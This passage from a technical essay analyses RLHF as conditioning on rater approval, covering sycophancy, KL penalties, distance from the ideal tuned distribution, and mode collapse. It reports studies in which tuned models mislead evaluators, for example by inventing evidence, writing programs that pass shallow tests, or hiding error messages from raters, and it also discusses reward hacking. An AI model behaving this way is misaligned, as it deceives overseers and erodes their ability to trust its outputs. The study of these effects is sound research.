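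Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any text that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy. In the Australian example it is 0.847 at β = 1, and it returns the probability of "Sydney" to 0.4. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false, and that knowledge again has to come from outside the votes.

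### Raters who overlook errors

Even raters who want the truth can fail to recognise it. An approval changes the odds that an answer is correct by the factor

P(approval | correct) / P(approval | incorrect).

If raters approve correct and incorrect answers equally often, the factor is 1 and their approval is not evidence of whether an answer is correct. Tuning can push the factor towards 1 by making incorrect answers more convincing.

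Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated their evaluators, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program.

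Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after tuning, while correctness barely changed. The next table shows how often evaluators approved incorrect outputs on questions that both the original and tuned models got wrong. The last column gives the largest factor by which an approval could raise the odds of correctness, assuming evaluators approved every correct output.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after tuning | Largest possible factor, before and after |
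|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% and 65.1% | 2.4 and 1.5 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% and 70.2% | 2.1 and 1.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% and 47.9% | 3.4 and 2.1 |

If a program has a 50% chance of being correct, an approval could raise that chance to at most 77% before tuning and 68% afterwards. The same approval is weaker evidence of correctness once the model has been trained to obtain it.

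Wen and colleagues found that the tuned models made up more persuasive evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Models trained on actual correctness instead gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The experiments used small models and strict time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or more careful raters.

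Even the most careful rater cannot see some errors. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed raters who see only part of what happened and have to guess the rest. They proved that, under certain conditions, RLHF leads a model to make its performance look better than it is, to put effort into impressing the rater, or both.

In an invented example, a model tries to install software and succeeds half of the time, but the rater sees only the log and approves if it contains no error message. The base model writes an honest log 90% of the time and hides all error messages the other 10%. Raters therefore approve half of the honest logs and all of the censored ones. If the reward is the logarithm of these approval rates, tuning raises the share of censored logs from 10% to 18% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, raters approve nearly every installation although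 half still fail, so an approval is almost no evidence that the software works.

### When a belief about approval can become one about facts

A defender of the approval reading can correctly reply that these are faults in the raters, and that well-informed approval is evidence about facts. Hubinger and colleagues likewise accept that conditioning on an observation also conditions on the facts when the observation implies them. Shapira and colleagues also measured score gaps that favoured correction on most prompts, and on those prompts stronger selection moved the output towards the truth.

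An actual verdict is the simplest case. Suppose an expert approves the answer "Canberra" 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Her approval multiplies the odds that it is true by 4.5, so a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital of Australia rises to 0.871. Here, unlike in the tuned distribution, the text is known, somebody has observed the verdict, and the uncertainty is about which city is the capital.

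The tuned probabilities also contain the reward model's forecast, and anyone who knows the base model's probabilities and β can recover it by the inversion that DPO uses:

forecast odds of the vote = (tuned odds / base odds)^β.

For the fully informed raters, the tuned odds are 2.25 at β = 1 and the base odds are 1.5, so the forecast odds are 1.5, or a 60% chance that raters choose "Canberra". At β = 0.1, the tuned odds are about 86.5, and the formula again gives forecast odds of 1.5. Because these raters always choose the capital, the forecast of their vote is also a credence about which city is the capital. The reward therefore contains this credence, and the tuned probability exaggerates it.

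Raters who are reliable but not perfect require one more step. Suppose they choose the true answer with probability a, whichever city it is, and let c be the credence that Canberra is the capital. The forecast vote v for "Canberra" and the credence are then related by

v = a · c + (1 − a) · (1 − c), so c = (v − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

With a = 0.8 and v = 0.6, the credence is 0.667. It is higher than the forecast because the raters' occasional mistakes move the vote towards an even split. If a = 0.5, the formula is undefined, because the raters' votes then give no information about the capital.

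The tuned probability can be the right credence about the capital. Suppose the two cities were equally likely before any evidence, and the base model's 60% and the reward model's 60% rest on bodies of evidence that are independent given the true capital. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds, and 0.692 at β = 1 is correct. Votes on related questions could supply some separate evidence, for instance if informed raters had preferred texts that place Australia's parliament in Canberra. But the two estimates usually rest on much of the same evidence, and even when they don't, any β below 1 counts the reward model's evidence more than once.

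All these conversions depend on how reliable the raters are on the specific question. The misinformed raters might choose the true answer 80% of the time on geography in general. A developer who applied that figure to their 30% vote for "Canberra" would conclude that Canberra has only a 17% chance of being the capital. The votes look the same whether raters know a fact or share a misconception, so she can distinguish the two only by checking their answers against a source independent of their approval.

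## Whether training reaches the conditioned distribution

Every tuned probability so far, including the 0.609 for "Sydney", belongs to the ideal distribution π*. In practice people use a trained network, and conclusions about π* apply to that network only if training brings it close enough to π*.

### Measuring the remaining distance

The proof by Korbak and colleagues also provides a measure of this distance. Reward minus penalty, J(π), equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), so

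KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z(x) − J(π)/β.

Models tuned from the same base model with the same reward and β have the same log Z(x), so a higher J means a smaller distance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses J to compare training methods. If one method's J is 0.1 higher than another's at β = 0.2, its model's distance from π* is 0.5 smaller.

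A developer cannot tell from J alone whether even the best method gets close to π*, because log Z(x) is normally unknown. They could estimate Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over drafts from the base model, but the number of drafts needed grows roughly as exp(KL(π* ‖ π0)). That is about 150 drafts for a divergence of 5 and almost 500 million for a divergence of 20. A sample that is too small usually misses the high-scoring texts, so the estimate comes out too low and the network looks closer to π* than it is.

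The formula for π* gives another check that avoids computing Z(x). For answers to the same prompt, log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) is linear in the score, with slope 1/β. A developer with the base model, the tuned model and the reward model can plot the tuned model's log ratio against the score for many answers and see which ones fall off the line. Some of the answers should come from the base model, because the tuned model rarely produces answers that training has made very unlikely.

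Zhao and colleagues chose strong penalties so that they could train close to convergence on a limited budget. They used β = 0.2 for a model with 135 million parameters and β = 2 for one with a billion. Going from two to four passes over 20,000 prompts brought only modest improvements, though the extra passes made a bigger difference with weaker penalties. Even a network that has converged can be far from π*, because convergence means only that further training changes little.

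### Why a network can miss its target

Limited capacity is one possible reason that training falls short of π*. Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent π*. A network generates one token at a time, but the reward depends on the finished text. To match π*, the network's probability for the first token would have to depend on the scores of every possible continuation.

Poor exploration is another cause. In the usual algorithms, the model writes answers, and training raises or lowers their probability. Other answers change only indirectly, because they resemble the sampled ones or because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose one answer has a base probability of one in a million and scores 1 point higher than all the others. At β = 0.05, π* gives it a probability of 99.8%, but a run that draws 100,000 answers to the prompt has a 90% chance of never seeing it.

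Zhao and colleagues showed the same problem with bad texts. They trained a small model, DistilGPT2, to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of continuations containing words from a list of mostly swear words. Standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress, because the model seldom wrote those words. The researchers' method trains a second network to find low-scoring texts and then lowers their probability directly. It reduced the total much further, with almost the same average reward. The experiment used no KL penalty, so it does not measure the distance to π*, but it shows that large errors in the probabilities of rare texts can have little effect on average reward.

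The divergence that training minimises also penalises some omissions only lightly. Suppose π* splits its probability equally between two groups of good answers, and a network gives one group 99.9%. KL(π ‖ π*), the *reverse* divergence, is only 0.685, because it averages over the texts the network writes, which almost never come from the neglected group. The *forward* divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), is 2.76. If the network dropped the group completely, the forward divergence would be infinite, but the reverse would rise only to log 2, or 0.693. At β = 0.05, dropping the group completely would lower J by only 0.035.

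Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this tolerance combines with limited capacity. In his example, a program gives 1 to correct outputs and 0 to wrong ones, so π* approaches the base model's distribution over correct outputs as β shrinks. The table compares that limit with two imperfect models.

| Distribution | Three correct outputs | Two wrong outputs | Share correct |
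|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.25 | 50% |
| Base model, correct outputs only | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0, 0 | 100% |
| Broad model | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335 | 0.028, 0.042 | 93% |
| Narrow model | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 0.01, 0.01 | 98% |

The broad model keeps the proportions among correct outputs, while the narrow one puts nearly all its probability on a single output. If a network could represent only these two, which one maximized J would depend on β. The broad model has the higher J at β = 0.1 (0.886 against 0.858), but the narrow one does at β = 0.05 (0.919 against 0.908). Lowering β therefore brings the target closer to the filtered base model but can move a limited network further from it.

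### Reward and the square root of divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, throughout RLHF training, expected reward was approximately linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues mention this regularity, which their Bayesian account did not explain.

The formula for π* goes some way towards explaining this. If the base model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, ideal tuning raises the average score by s²/β, at a divergence of s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

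gain in reward = s · √(2 · KL).

In the Australian example the scores are not normally distributed, but the formula still predicts a gain of 0.174 at β = 1, close to the actual 0.177. The regularity would follow if training took the model through distributions close to π* for gradually decreasing values of β.

However, almost any smooth change to a model starts out this way, because the reward shifts in proportion to the size of the change and the divergence grows with its square. A straight line is therefore weak evidence that training approaches π*. The slope is more informative, because no model can have a higher average reward than π* at the same divergence. With s = 1, π* gains 4 at a divergence of 8. A model that gains only 3 there is less efficient than π*, which would gain 3 at a divergence of 4.5.

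### Early stopping and over-optimisation

Developers can also limit the divergence by stopping training early instead of using a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues discussed this choice in 2023, drawing on experiments Gao and colleagues published in 2022 on *over-optimisation*, another name for reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same divergence, an explicit penalty led to a higher score from the reward model but no more true reward, the quality the score is supposed to measure.

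Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of limit may differ little in practice. They noted that PPO implicitly limits how much the model changes at each step. They doubted that the formal Bayesian result covers implicit limits, and they inferred from the higher scores that penalised models learn something different. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger language model mainly raised the true reward at the start of tuning. This fits the idea that a larger model gives tuning a better prior to update, but Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that other accounts might predict the same.

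The difference matters more for the approval reading. When only two answers are possible, every distribution between the base model and certainty is π* for some β. For example, a run that stops when "Sydney" reaches 0.7 has reached π* for β = 0.676. With more answers this may not hold, because π* always keeps the base model's ratio between texts with equal scores. If an unpenalised run happens to raise the probability of one of two texts with equal scores first and stops there, its distribution is not π* for any β.

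Over-optimisation can also occur without any training. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies methods that use the reward to select among the base model's drafts. One is exponentially weighted selection, which approximates π*. Another is best-of-n sampling, the limit of exponentially weighted selection as β approaches zero. As the number of drafts grows, best-of-n relies increasingly on the highest scores, where the reward model is most likely to overestimate quality. Bringing a network closer to π* therefore cannot prevent over-optimisation if the reward is wrong.

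Hsu and colleagues compare exponential weighting with a more cautious rule that multiplies each answer's base probability by its score, counting negative scores as zero. If the score is a rater's probability of approval, this rule is exactly Bayes' rule. According to their analysis, exponential weighting works better when high-scoring answers are rare, and the cautious rule works better when many answers score near the maximum.

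### Evidence from lost diversity

A network can lose diversity and still reach π*, because π* itself can favor one answer heavily. At β = 0.1, it gives "Sydney" 99.97%. When Hubinger and colleagues call mode collapse a departure from the Bayesian ideal, they mean that a model settles on one successful kind of output and fails to explore others that may be equally good.

The clearest evidence comes from tasks with a checker. Researchers measure the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a reward for correctness, π* raises the probability of success on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so this chance should never fall. Dymetman reports that it often falls after such training, sometimes below the base model's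 level, even though the model succeeds more often on its first attempt. Such networks cannot match π* on the problems they have become less likely to solve.

*PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports that a penalty of β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but led to substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, this penalty makes the odds of success under π* e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times those of the base model. π* would therefore almost always solve a problem that the base model solved once in a million attempts. Unless the base model practically never solved the problems that the trained network failed, the network was far from π*, even though the researchers regarded this penalty as strong.

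Comparisons with the base model are harder to interpret. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence between a tuned model and its starting model in both directions. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π0), but the forward divergence, KL(π0 ‖ π), fell much more slowly. The paper attributes this to the tuned model dropping groups of solutions. For the ideal distribution π*, the forward divergence can instead fall faster. On a problem that the base model solves 20% of the time, raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces the reverse divergence of π* from 1.61 to 0.11 and the forward divergence from 6.39 to 0.10. The *ARMOR* result therefore suggests that the tuned model differs from π*, but the comparison depends on the difficulty of the problems, because the forward divergence of π* can also fall more slowly on very hard ones.

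*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. This trade-off was worthwhile only when the base model was already reasonably capable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. That helps to explain why a weak penalty gives little protection. But for any positive β, π* still has the highest J, so a network that falls short of π* must do so for other reasons.

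### Filtering and training on ratings

Some methods condition on a verdict directly. Filtering the base model's drafts by raters' approval yields the posterior exactly, but it takes many drafts. In the Australian example, a developer who requires ten independent approvals needs about 90 drafts for each accepted text.

The developer can fine-tune the model on the accepted texts instead of filtering every time somebody asks a question. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that this minimises the forward divergence from the filtered distribution. This divergence heavily penalises giving too little probability to any group of accepted texts, but the model may still give some probability to texts that the filter would reject.

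They tested this trade-off on formal proofs in Lean, a system that checks proofs automatically. They trained networks towards the base model's distribution over correct proofs, using a family of divergences ranging from forward to reverse. Networks trained near the forward end solved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method they compared, while those trained near the reverse end were more often right on the first attempt. The target was the same throughout, so the choice of divergence accounts for the difference.

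An equivalent experiment for the approval reading would use one base model and one kind of human verdict. The developer would fine-tune one copy of the model on approved drafts and train another by reinforcement learning at β = 1, with the logarithm of the approval probability as its reward. Both copies would ideally reach the same distribution, which the approved drafts would illustrate. If the reward model predicted the verdicts well but the copy trained by reinforcement learning rarely produced some common kind of approved text, training would be at fault. The Lean experiment is close to this design, but its verdicts come from a proof checker instead of human raters.

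Another copy could learn from all the drafts, each labelled with its verdict. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related method, the *decision transformer*, which predicts a reward and then writes a text that receives it. Users can ask for a particular level of reward instead of the highest possible one. This can backfire if they ask for a reward far above any in the training data, because the model hasn't learned what such a text looks like. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that training on rated texts may not preserve the base model's safety properties if those texts differ greatly from the pretraining data.

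In his thesis, Korbak found that conditional training, which labels pretraining text as good or bad, produced better-aligned models than the other methods he tried for using feedback during pretraining. The models also resisted adversarial prompts better. These results support conditional training, but they don't show how it compares with the reward tuning that the approval reading describes.

### Direct preference optimisation

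DPO, which has the same target π*, replaces each score in the loss on votes with β · log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). For each vote, training then minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(winner|x)/π0(winner|x)) − log(π(loser|x)/π0(loser|x))]).

However, a finite set of votes may not determine the whole distribution. Suppose raters compared only "Sydney" and "Canberra", and the base model gives "Melbourne" almost no probability. A network that gives "Sydney" 0.304, "Canberra" 0.196 and "Melbourne" 0.5 has the same ratio between the first two probabilities as π*, so it has the same DPO loss, although half of its answers are "Melbourne", which nobody rated. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would strongly discourage the "Melbourne" answers. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that DPO may fail to suppress undesirable outputs that are rare or absent in the preference data.

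### The penalty and the reward in current training

Recent papers differ on how standard the KL penalty is. Zhao and colleagues call it common practice, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* states that most practical methods include one. Dymetman presents the penalty as part of GRPO, the dominant algorithm for training with correctness checkers, but cites 2025 work that recommends dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some researchers set β to zero. These papers describe research methods and do not establish how often the companies behind major chat models keep the penalty.

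Without a penalty, the objective no longer includes the base model as a prior. Any distribution confined to the highest-scoring texts then maximizes the objective, and the formula for π* no longer identifies one of them as the result of an update. The network still starts from the base model, which may keep it nearby.

When the reward comes from a program that checks mathematical answers, the tuned model is at best conditioned on the program accepting the text, not on a rater approving it. A chat model may go through preference tuning and then training with a checker. If the checker stage penalises departures from the preference-tuned model, that model becomes the new prior. The ideal result multiplies its probabilities by a further factor for correctness, so the raters' influence remains. Without this penalty, nothing in the checker stage's objective preserves that influence.
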